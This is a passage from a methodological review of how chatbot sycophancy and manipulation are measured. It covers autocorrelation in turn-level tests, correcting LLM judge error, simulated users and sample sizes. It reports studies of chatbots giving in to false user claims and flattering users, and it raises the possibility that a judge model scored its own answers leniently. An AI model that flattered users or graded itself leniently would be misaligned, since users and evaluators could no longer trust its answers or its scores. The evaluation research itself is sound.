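The effective sample size for a correlation depends on the product of the metric's and the label's autocorrelations, as described earlier. Schessl uses the formula for a mean, which leaves out the label. The error is clearest in the paper's appendix, where Schessl imagines replacing the judge's labels with independent random ones and says that a pooled test of a metric with an autocorrelation of 0.928 would then give false positives about 70% of the time.

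The correct figure is about 5%, because independent labels have no autocorrelation, which makes the product zero. The 70% figure would be about right for a test of the metric's average, where the standard error would be about 5.2 times too small.

This also undermines the paper's claim that the correction works the same way whatever the source of the labels. If a judge tends to mark long runs of turns as manipulative, its labels need a larger correction than labels that switch back and forth.

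The judge's labels probably came in runs or differed between conversations, so pooled tests of these data are still likely to overstate the evidence. One sign of this is that the correlation with the "malicious" label rose from 0.08 to 0.16 when Schessl replaced the best embedding metric with a weighted average of its current and earlier values. If each label had been related only to the metric's value at the same turn, this smoothing would have lowered the correlation to about 0.06. The increase suggests that manipulative labels go with values that stay high for more than one turn.

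Smoothing also raised the metric's autocorrelation from 0.06 to 0.70. For the correlation of 0.16, the pooled 95% confidence interval was 0.142 to 0.178, and the paper's corrected interval was 0.118 to 0.202. The corrected interval's exact width is doubtful because it uses the formula for a mean. It still illustrates that a result can be much less precise than a pooled analysis suggests and yet be well above zero.

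The size of the overcorrection depends on the label's autocorrelation, which the paper doesn't report. If the autocorrelation is 0.928 for the running total and 0.5 for the label, the product formula gives an effective sample size of about 4,260, nearly ten times the paper's 435. Some of the 34 associations may have failed only because of this overcorrection. The bootstrap doesn't have this problem, and its results alone would have been easier to interpret.

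### Five users are too few

Both corrections could also be too weak, because they treat conversations with the same user as independent. Suppose one of the five users often tried to provoke the chatbots and also wrote unusually long messages. That user's conversations would contain more manipulative replies, and any metric affected by message length would correlate with the label. Resampling conversations would not show that the association came from one user, because nearly every resample would contain many of that user's conversations.

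MacKinnon and colleagues write that cluster-robust inference assumes, among other things, that researchers know which cluster each observation belongs to. Here the right cluster may well be the user, and as calculated earlier, even a weak resemblance between the same user's conversations could remove most of the evidence.

Clustering by user would not fix the analysis, because there were only five users. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for economists, cites rules of thumb that require 30 to 42 clusters, or perhaps 20 if they are all the same size. With so few users, no method can give a dependable answer about users in general. Even if an association had the same direction in all five, a two-sided sign test would give a p-value of 0.06.

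Schessl acknowledges that the results come from five users and one language, and does not claim that the 42% figure applies universally. Schessl could usefully have reported the main associations separately for each user, or recalculated them with each user left out in turn. The held-out conversations can't show whether the results hold for other people, because Schessl divided the data by conversation and did not recruit new users.

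### The principles and the checklist

The paper ends with five design principles and a checklist of five items for authors and reviewers. They overlap but don't match exactly.

| Subject | Design principle | Checklist item |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of metric | Prefer changes between turns to raw values | Check metrics with autocorrelation above 0.5 at the conversation level, and consider using changes |
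| Autocorrelation | Report it beside every turn-level result | Compute it for every metric and flag values above 0.5 |
| Effective sample size | None | Report it beside the number of turns, using the formula for a mean |
| Clustering | Always cluster by conversation | Use a conversation-level bootstrap, cluster-robust standard errors or a mixed-effects model, and label pooled tests as exploratory |
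| Order of tests | Screen with pooled tests, then confirm with clustered ones | None |
| Inflation rate | Report it | Report it |

The advice on clustering is sound, provided that researchers cluster by user or scenario when conversations share one. Reporting autocorrelation takes little effort and is informative, but a study of correlations needs to report it for the label as well as the metric. The cut-off of 0.5 has little support, since families below it lost as many findings as those above it. The item on effective sample size should be limited to averages over a single long series, where its formula applies.

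The study used a pre-registered plan and held-out conversations, but the checklist has no item for either. It also doesn't cover whether the labels are accurate or how many users the conversations came from.

#### Using changes instead of levels

First-differencing, recommended under the first principle, replaces each value of a metric with its change since the previous turn. This suits a running total, because the change is the new score for that turn. In Schessl's data, differencing reduced the autocorrelation of one running total from 0.93 to 0.12, an unusually large drop given that the average for this kind of metric after differencing was 0.44.

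For other metrics, differencing changes the question. Suppose a chatbot's flattery scores over seven replies are 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8 and 8, and a judge labels the last four replies manipulative. The scores have a correlation of 1 with the labels. The changes from one reply to the next are 0, 0, 6, 0, 0 and 0, and their correlation with the labels is only 0.32. The first correlation tests whether the chatbot flatters more in manipulative replies, while the second tests whether flattery has just increased in those replies. Both are reasonable questions, but a study that switches from one to the other has changed its estimand.

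Sycophancy that builds up slowly under pressure is especially easy to lose this way. Afyouni and colleagues object to pre-whitening, a more general way of removing autocorrelation before an analysis, for a similar reason. Pre-whitening weakens slow fluctuations and amplifies fast ones, but the slow ones are what they study in their brain-scan data.

Differencing can even create dependence. If a metric's values are independent from turn to turn, its turn-to-turn changes have an autocorrelation of −0.5, because an unusually high value produces a rise followed by a fall. More generally, if the metric follows an AR(1) pattern with autocorrelation r, the changes have an autocorrelation of −(1 − r)/2. Negative autocorrelation can make a pooled test too cautious, which contradicts the paper's statement that the bias is always "inflation, never deflation".

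Researchers can instead keep the original metric and correct the test for autocorrelation. *Comparison of methods to account for autocorrelation in correlation analyses*, a simulation study based on fish data, found that a modified correction of this kind kept false positives close to the intended rate. For chatbot data, resampling whole conversations also corrects for autocorrelation, without requiring a model of it.

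#### The inflation rate as a statistic

Schessl recommends that every turn-level study report its inflation rate and suggests close scrutiny when it exceeds 30%. But the rate depends heavily on how strong the associations are and how much data the study has.

Suppose a pooled analysis puts an association 4 standard errors from zero, but the true variance is 6.7 times what that analysis assumes. The corrected distance is only 1.5 standard errors, so the association is no longer significant. With four times as many conversations, the distances would be 8 and 3.1, and the association would remain significant after correction. If this were the study's only finding, the larger sample would lower the inflation rate from 100% to 0%, even though the turns resembled each other as much as before.

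The rate can therefore be low even when the standard errors are badly wrong. All three rolling-window findings in Schessl's data stayed significant after correction, despite an average autocorrelation of 0.91, because the associations were strong. The rate also misses pooled tests that were too cautious, because it excludes associations that become significant only after correction.

The ratio of the clustered standard error to the pooled one is a better measure. It has no cut-off, applies to each result separately and falls below 1 when pooling overstates the uncertainty. Miller reported this ratio in the comparison of three language-model tests described earlier.

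### Do other studies have the same problem?

Schessl surveyed 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that, according to the selection criteria, tested turn-level measures across pooled turns. Twenty-six of them did not report autocorrelation, correct for it or discuss the loss of effective sample size. The other four built dependence between turns into their models, two of them only partly, but did not report cluster-robust significance either.

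This is reasonable evidence that such corrections are uncommon. It is weaker evidence about how many published results are wrong, because Schessl did not reanalyse any of the 30 papers or describe the search method. The list also includes a survey article and several papers that mainly introduce collections of conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Missing corrections matter much less in a paper whose main contribution is a data set. Only one of the 26, SycEval, is listed as a sycophancy study.

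There is also no good basis for applying the 42% to other metrics. The paper predicts an autocorrelation of 0.3 to 0.6 for LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, and similar ranges for other tools, but it guessed these ranges from the type of metric without measuring them. It then tells researchers who use such tools to expect at least the inflation rates it found for the corresponding type in its own data. That advice would be hard to justify even with measured values, because autocorrelation did not predict the losses in that data.

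An accurate citation would say that in one collection of conversations from five users, 34 of 81 associations that were significant in a pooled analysis failed a stricter test. The paper is also indexed under a newer title, *Dependence-Aware Inference for Turn-Level Analyses of LLM Conversations*, which omits the 42% figure and the word "spurious". The newer title fits the part of the work that holds up best, the case for clustering by conversation. That case rests on how researchers collect the data, so it would be just as strong if the inflation rate in these conversations had been 10%.

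## How should LLM judges and simulated users be checked?

Clustering by conversation corrects the width of a confidence interval but not its centre. The centre is wrong if the judge mislabels conversations or the simulated users behave unlike real ones, so researchers have to check both against people.

### How judge errors shift a rate

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can miss sycophantic conversations or wrongly flag others. Its sensitivity is the share of sycophantic conversations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-sycophantic conversations that it does not flag. Both are measured against the labels of careful human raters, who may themselves disagree about what sycophancy is.

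Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and a chatbot gives in to the user in 143 of 1,000 conversations. On average, the verdicts would look like this:

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gave in | 114 | 29 | 143 |
| Chatbot held firm | 86 | 771 | 857 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The judge's labels give a rate of 20% when the true rate is 14.3%. The judge mislabels a smaller share of the firm conversations than of the sycophantic ones, but there are six times as many firm ones, so false alarms outnumber misses. The ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 17.5% to 22.5% and excludes the true rate. Using 100,000 conversations would narrow the interval to between 19.8% and 20.2% but would not correct the judge's overestimate.

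*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. This judge's two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is one third. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. It would report a rate of 10% for a chatbot that never gave in, so when the behaviour is rare, most of the reported rate can be judge error.

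### Correcting the rate

The judge flags some conversations correctly and some by mistake, so:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

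true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the example, this is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10/0.70, or 14.3%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how informative the judge is. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the other numbers, so the correction cannot fix the results of a judge with a J near 0. The corrected rate can also be negative. With the same judge, an observed rate of 8% would give −2.9%, which indicates sampling noise or a wrong estimate of the specificity.

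### Putting the judge's uncertainty into the interval

Nobody knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly. Researchers estimate them from a calibration set, which is a sample of conversations that both people and the judge have labelled. The interval for the corrected rate has to include the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues give the large-sample variance as:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

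Here p is the observed rate in n conversations, θ is the corrected rate, and Se and Sp are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ conversations that people labelled sycophantic and m₀ that they labelled not sycophantic. Only the first term shrinks when the judge scores more conversations.

Suppose people label another 200 conversations, drawn at random from the same source, and find about 29 of them sycophantic. The table compares ways the researchers could use the 1,000 verdicts and the 200 labels, if the labels happen to match the true rates.

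| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate | 20.0% | 17.5% to 22.5% |
| Correction, treating the judge's error rates as known | 14.3% | 10.7% to 17.8% |
| Correction, including uncertainty in the error rates | 14.3% | 7.1% to 21.5% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 14.3% | 9.4% to 19.1% |
| Human labels and judge combined (PPI++) | 14.3% | 10.3% to 18.3% |

The interval for the corrected estimate is twice as wide when it accounts for uncertainty in the judge's error rates as when it treats them as known. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it would still run from 8.0% to 20.5%. The 200 human labels give a narrower interval without the judge. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies. The correction did not beat a direct estimate from the same human labels for any of the seven. On AlpacaEval,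 an easier benchmark, the correction did beat the direct estimate.

PPI++, in the last row, starts with the failure rate that human labels give for the 200 conversations, then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's failure rate on the 1,000 and its rate on the 200. If the judge flags a larger share of the 1,000, the 200 probably contained unusually few failures, so the estimate goes up. If the judge is poor, the fraction is small and the estimate stays close to the human rate.

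PPI++ needs labelled conversations that represent the ones under study. Lee and colleagues show that methods like PPI++ become biased when sycophancy is more or less common in the calibration set than in the test set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. PPI++ therefore looks like the better choice for a new study that can label a random sample of its own conversations, while the Rogan–Gladen correction is for studies whose calibration set comes from elsewhere.

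As before, repeated scenarios call for clustering, here in the calibration set as well as in the test.

### When a judge treats two chatbots differently

Suppose a second chatbot has the same true rate of 14.3%, but its replies are easier to judge, perhaps because it is less effusive when it holds firm. The judge's specificity on this chatbot is 0.95. The observed rate is then 0.143 × 0.80 + 0.857 × 0.05, or 15.7%, so the second chatbot appears 4.3 percentage points less sycophantic than the first. With 1,000 conversations for each chatbot, an ordinary test would find this difference significant (p ≈ 0.01).

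Correcting both chatbots' rates with the judge's error rates on the first chatbot widens the false gap from 4.3 points to 6.1, because the second chatbot's corrected rate becomes (0.157 + 0.90 − 1)/0.70, or 8.2%. Only a separate calibration set for each chatbot removes the false gap.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a similar case, in which two judges marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's.

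| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | +4.8 points |
| Raw judge verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ put the correct model ahead but overstated its lead.

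In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges' J did not differ significantly between the models. Correcting with a shared calibration set still gave Qwen a significant lead of 5.7 or 8.9 points. A non-significant difference in J is therefore weak grounds for sharing a calibration set.

These judges were marking exam answers, so we can't assume their errors would be the same size when judging sycophancy. But the same mechanism applies whenever a judge finds one chatbot's style harder to read, which seems at least as likely with tone and flattery as with biology. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each model with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when these look bad instead of choosing the estimator that gives the most convenient answer.

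### How many conversations people should label

Few sycophancy studies plan their human validation as carefully as *Why LLMs Give In*, the medical study with 1.2 million trials. The first author and a licensed physician each labelled the same 480 trials. The researchers used a power analysis to choose a sample large enough to distinguish a kappa of 0.80 between judge and raters from one of 0.60.

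The 480 trials covered only ten medical questions, with 48 trials on each. Trials on the same question share a correct answer and a false claim, so they are not independent. If the trials had been independent, 173 would have been enough. Assuming an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the researchers multiplied 173 by a design effect of 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35. They then multiplied by 0.75 because averaging over two raters reduces the noise. This gave 435, which they rounded up to 480.

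The calculation is a good model, but it depends on the assumed 0.05. At 0.10, the study would have needed about 740 trials. It had 500 questions to choose from, and using more of them with fewer labelled trials per question would have been safer.

The judge reached a kappa of 0.866 against the labels that the raters agreed on after discussion. This is strong agreement, but it is of little use for checking the study's headline rates, because the researchers balanced the sample so that the judge had flagged half the trials, whereas it flagged only 4.65% across the whole study. In the balanced sample, a kappa of 0.866 means that the judge and raters disagreed on about 32 of the 480 trials. The effect of these disagreements on the estimated true rate depends on how many were in trials the judge had flagged.

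| Where the disagreements fell | Implied true rate |
|---|---|
| All in flagged trials (false alarms) | 4.0% |
| Half in each | 11% |
| All in cleared trials (misses) | 17% |

These figures are rough, because ten questions may not represent 500. The spread arises because the study has about 20 cleared trials for every flagged one, so each miss in the balanced sample represents about 20 times as many trials as each false alarm. Balancing by verdict is a sensible way to find enough rare failures to check, but it makes kappa alone insufficient. Readers also need the full table of human labels against judge verdicts, and any correction has to weight the two halves back to their real proportions.

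The study's judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the five models under test. When users challenged an earlier answer, its rate of giving in was 0.41%, compared with 2.7% to 14.1% for the other models. It may be the firmest model, but reporting agreement figures separately for each model would help to rule out the possibility that it scored its own answers too leniently.

For a second task, labelling sentences in the models' reasoning, the researchers also report the agreement between the two people, a kappa of 0.814. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.734. The human figure is a useful benchmark because a judge can hardly be expected to agree with people more closely than they agree with each other.

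### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

In the study of 202 conversations, two runs of one judge agreed well, but this does not show that the judge was accurate. A judge that mistakes every polite reply for surrender would also give consistent results. Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation but does not correct systematic mistakes of this kind.

Using a second judge can reveal mistakes that repeated scoring by the same judge would miss. In the 2026 pushback study, Schessl had GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 score the same 100 conversations, half of them debates and half built on questions with a false premise.

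| | Debates | False premises |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between the judges | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| Replies on which they disagreed | 5.2% | 26.8% |
| Replies that GPT-4o scored as giving in | 31.2% | 39.2% |
| Replies that Haiku scored as giving in | 35.6% | 12.4% |

GPT-4o labelled the chatbot as giving in at some point in 72% of the false-premise conversations, and Haiku did so in 40%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would not know that the judges disagreed. Schessl suggests that it is easy to see whether a chatbot has abandoned its side of a debate, but harder to tell whether it has accepted a false premise or politely avoided it.

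The judges' rates on false premises differ by 26.8 points, exactly the share of replies on which they disagreed. In every disagreement, therefore, GPT-4o flagged a reply that Haiku cleared, so the judges were applying different thresholds rather than making random errors. Schessl recommends combining several judges in such cases, but averaging a strict judge and a lenient one only gives a rate between the two. Someone has to decide which threshold matches the definition, and Schessl acknowledges that humans have not yet validated these labels.

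Another approach is to give the judge replies whose order is known in advance. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) used a language model to write five replies to each of a set of personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged from critical through neutral, affirmative and sycophantic to "hyper-sycophantic", which glorifies the user's view. Three experts checked the replies, and then about 1,000 people rated them on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective". Perceived sycophancy rose with the intended level, most sharply between affirmative and sycophantic.

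Four language models then rated the same replies 100 times each, without being told the levels. Their scores also rose across the levels, so they passed the ranking test, but they used the scale differently from people and the scores differed in overall level. This matters whenever a study turns scores into a rate, because a judge that scored every reply one point higher than people would rank the replies perfectly but still push many affirmative replies over a fixed cut-off.

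The judges' internal consistency, measured by Cronbach's alpha, was above 0.99. This shows that a judge's answers to the six statements rose and fell together, but not that they were accurate. The same would happen if one overall impression, right or wrong, determined all six answers.

Constructed replies make a good first test because a judge that fails it is clearly unusable. As with the Social Sycophancy Scale, passing is weaker evidence of how well the judge scores ordinary replies. Yu and Rau then ranked ten current models by their replies to 20 real conflicts and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least sycophantic. Only language models scored those replies, so the ranking still needs to be checked against human ratings. Each judge also received all the replies together, with an instruction to treat each in isolation, which separate requests would have guaranteed.

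### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the best controlled comparison of real and simulated users so far. In it, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 airline and retail customer-service tasks, each dealing with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

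The simulated customers were easier to deal with. Of GPT-4o's messages, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's. Simulators volunteered details that people left out. When something went wrong, people complained, whereas simulators tended to try another approach politely. Success rates with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation were lower than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' trouble following the role instructions, so a simulator can produce a harder test without being more realistic.

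*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences across 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. The study summarised what the user wanted in each of 1,000 real conversations, then had seven simulators pursue the same goals. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while the six prompt-based simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102 and praised the chatbot far more often. The comparison is less controlled than Zhou and colleagues' because the simulators all talked to GPT-4o-mini, while the real users had talked to various other chatbots.

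Simulated users could make sycophancy look rarer or more common than it is. A cooperative simulated user soon stops arguing, but sycophancy tests usually tell the simulated user to persist, which may make it more stubborn than most real people. Neither comparison involved users defending a false belief, so a sycophancy study needs its own comparison.

More elaborate prompts do not reliably make simulated users behave more like real ones. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's persona to reflect their findings, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Liu and colleagues gave simulators a persona tailored to each task, such as a newly diagnosed diabetic. The simulators' pattern of disclosing personal details was then even less like real users' than it was with a generic persona.

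Some researchers ask experts whether simulated conversations look real. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test of chatbot safety in adolescent mental health, four clinicians assessed ten conversations without knowing which of two simulators had played the teenager. This can catch an implausible character, but *VERA-MH* (2026), a similar test, notes that there is no agreed standard of realism. Clinicians' experience comes from therapy sessions, whereas people talk to chatbots more directly. Judging conversations one at a time also misses what Liu and colleagues found by comparing whole distributions, because a patient, articulate user is believable individually even if a population made up only of such users is unrealistic.

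Simulated users may still be adequate when a study only needs to measure differences accurately. If they make every chatbot look 10 points firmer, the difference between two chatbots stays the same. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites work by Kirk and colleagues that found similar slopes for real participants and their simulated twins, meaning that a given change affected both to a similar degree. It also cites evidence that the choice of simulator changes how often an agent succeeds. Whether differences found with simulated users also hold for real users therefore needs to be tested in each setting.

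Sometimes it would be unethical to compare simulated users directly with real people. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) paired distressed simulated users with a deliberately sycophantic assistant, which its researchers could not have done with real people. The simulated users responded only slightly to the sycophancy, but the researchers warn that this is not evidence that such an assistant is safe.

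### Shared personas and what to report

If researchers write ten personas for simulated users and run 20 conversations with each, each persona is a cluster, as a real user would be. A claim about users in general then rests on ten clusters, not 200 independent conversations.

Most studies use one model with one basic prompt for every simulated user. All the conversations then belong to a single cluster, so the data can't be used to estimate how much the result would change with another simulator. Researchers have to either limit their claim to that simulator or repeat part of the study with others. Agreement between simulators shows that the result doesn't depend on one prompt, but the result may still not hold for people, since the simulators may share the same faults.

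*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends specifying and validating the simulated user as a component of the measurement before testing with it. The specification should include the model version and the full prompt. According to *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a blog post on two such systems, a typical prompt contains a persona, information hidden from the chatbot, and rules for conversing. The study should also report the number of personas, the number of conversations with each, and the rule for ending a conversation.

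A study should state whether the user's messages were fixed or adapted to the chatbot's replies. Fixed messages put every chatbot under the same pressure but can stop making sense when a chatbot asks an unexpected question. Adaptive messages stay coherent, but the pressure can differ between chatbots. If the simulated user drops its false claim in 10% of conversations with one chatbot and 30% with another, the second will look firmer because it faced less pressure. Researchers can measure how often the simulated user drops its claim by having people check a sample of its messages, and should report the rate for each chatbot.

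To compare simulated users with people, Zhou and colleagues suggest a design that most teams could afford. Simulators run the full test, and people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes easy and hard cases. The study then reports whether the ranking of the systems and the main conclusions are the same with people as with simulators.

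## How many conversations are enough, and what does finding no failures show?

A study can have an accurate judge, realistic simulated users and the right clusters, and still be too small to answer its question. Researchers can calculate the size they need in advance if they decide how large a difference between chatbots would matter.

### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result if a real difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They should plan for the smallest difference that would change a decision, such as which model a company releases.

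Suppose one chatbot is sycophantic in 10% of conversations and another in 15%. If each conversation gets one yes-or-no verdict and all conversations are independent, the number needed per model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680 conversations per model. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller differences take many more conversations to detect. Telling 10% from 20% takes about 200 per model, and telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800.

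With only 200 conversations per model, a study comparing two models with true rates of 10% and 15% would have 33% power, so it would miss the difference about two times in three. When the study did detect the difference, it would overestimate its size, because the observed gap would have to be at least 6.5 points to be significant, and the true gap is 5 points.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its 200 cases per group gave 80% statistical power only for detecting differences about as large as that between 10% and 20%, and that its comparisons for single models had between 42% and 80% power.

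### Using the same scenarios for both models

The figure of 680 is too low if conversations share scenarios. Suppose researchers run 20 conversations on each scenario, the ICC between conversations on the same scenario is 0.1, and each model gets different scenarios. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so each model needs about 2,000 conversations, spread over 100 scenarios.

Giving both models the same scenarios reduces this number, because a hard scenario is then hard for both. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives a formula for medical trials in which every cluster receives both treatments. For m conversations per scenario with each model, it becomes:

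design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC − m × η

Here η is the correlation between one model's result and the other's on the same scenario. If η is 0.05, the design effect falls to 1.9 and the study needs about 1,300 conversations per model. If η is 0.08, it needs about 900. When the two models have similar ICCs, η can't be much larger than the ICC, which limits the possible saving.

The evalci package from Chandrahas can calculate the number for independent conversations. Researchers then need to multiply it by the design effect.

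### Scenarios, repeated runs and turns

Repeated runs help less than new scenarios because they reduce only one of two sources of variance. Miller separates the two. For n independent scenarios with K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

The model has an underlying rate of giving in, x, for each scenario, and Var(x) measures how much that rate differs between scenarios. E(σ²) is the average variance between runs of the same scenario, which comes from randomness in how the model samples its responses. Running each scenario more times reduces only the error from E(σ²), while adding scenarios reduces the error from both.

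In Miller's earlier example of evenly spread chances, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6, for a total variance of 1/4. More runs reduce only the E(σ²) part, so two runs cut the total by a third and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated runs can help much less in practice. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%, and no model's by more than 23%. On about 80% of problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, so further runs had little variation to average out. These limits apply to claims about new problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, Var(x) does not count as uncertainty, so enough repeated runs can make the interval as narrow as the researchers like.

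Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same scenarios. Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared thousands of pairs of models and found that the randomness of responses usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. The two results are compatible because pairing cancels much of the variation between questions but none of the variation between runs. Miller calculates, in an example with 198 questions, that going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He repeats the paired variance error mentioned earlier, and the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

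The best number of runs also depends on what a scenario costs to write and check. Zhou, Wen and colleagues give the optimum for a single model as:

K = √[E(σ²)/Var(x) × cost of a scenario / cost of a run]

With an ICC of 0.1, E(σ²)/Var(x) is 9. If a scenario costs as much as ten conversations, the best number of runs per scenario is 9 or 10. The next table applies the same costs to the comparison of 10% with 15%, with both models tested on the same scenarios and η set to 0.05.

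| Conversations per scenario, each model | Scenarios needed | Conversations per model | Total cost, in conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 650 | 7,800 |
| 5 | 157 | 785 | 3,140 |
| 10 | 96 | 960 | 2,880 |
| 20 | 65 | 1,300 | 3,250 |

The cost changes little between 5 and 20 conversations per scenario, so a rough guess at the ICC is enough. When several designs cost about the same, the one with the most scenarios is safest, because methods that treat each scenario as a cluster become unreliable with few clusters. Varying the user's wording or persona between runs covers more of the population than repeating identical input. A pilot with two or three runs per scenario is enough to estimate the variance between scenarios and the variance within them.

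Adding turns to each conversation is usually the least useful way to enlarge a study. In the earlier example with an ICC of 0.3 between turns, doubling the length of each conversation from 20 to 40 turns raised the effective sample size by only 6%. Longer conversations also change what a study measures, so their length should depend on the claim being tested.

Some of the budget may be better spent on judging than on more conversations. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed 141 responses to a safety test and projected that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating every judgement eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

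If a judge favours one model's style, adding scenarios won't remove that preference. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated that with one judge and unlimited test items, two models' scores would still have to differ by 0.40 to 1.09 points on a 0–5 scale, depending on the test, for the difference to be significant. The nine judges in that analysis included a deliberately weak one, and six current models agreed more closely with each other. Asking judges which of two replies was better almost eliminated the problem, although the reply shown first then won 8.6 percentage points more often.

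### Why lowering the temperature does not help

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses its words. At zero, it always picks the most likely next word, so repeated runs give nearly identical results and E(σ²) almost disappears. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to gain precision.

If a test has one-word answers and the chance of giving in is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across scenarios, then at temperature zero the chatbot always gives in where that chance was above one half and never where it was below. Var(x) triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which was already the total variance of a single run, so the study gains no precision and repeated runs can no longer help.

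Temperature zero may also change the average. If the chances range from one third to 1, the rate of giving in rises from 67% to 75%. A fall in the rate is more worrying for safety, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in 10% of runs on every scenario could appear perfectly safe at temperature zero. Researchers should therefore test a chatbot at the temperature its users get.

### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

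*PresenceBench* illustrates how little a non-significant result can show. Chatbots that received guidance matched to the user's state broke a minimum safety rule in 6 of 72 cases, compared with 1 of 72 without it. The difference was not significant (p = 0.116), but its 95% interval ran from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points. The guidance could have made no difference or caused many more failures, and *PresenceBench* rightly draws no conclusion.

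To show that two chatbots are about equally safe, researchers need an equivalence test. They first state a margin, which is the largest difference in either direction that they would consider unimportant. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the usual method, two one-sided tests. One tests whether the difference is above the lower margin, and the other whether it is below the upper margin. If both are significant at 5%, the chatbots count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margins.

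If both chatbots are truly sycophantic in 10% of conversations, showing equivalence within 3 percentage points with 80% power takes about 1,700 independent conversations per model. A developer who only needs to show that a new model is at most 3 points worse can use just one of the two tests, which takes about 1,240 per model. Both numbers need the same adjustments for shared scenarios as before.

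Published claims of equivalence often lack a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had stated a margin in advance. In Singh's example, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 questions, but on 17.7% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,730 questions, but the formula used gives only 60% power when the models are truly equal, because two one-sided tests must both succeed. Lakens's formula, which accounts for this, gives about 3,800.

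Researchers should base the margin on the consequences of a failure, and they have to set it before they see the data. Lakens suggests that when they have no such basis, they can use the smallest effect their sample can detect as the margin. That would be a poor rule for safety, because the smallest studies would get the widest margins.

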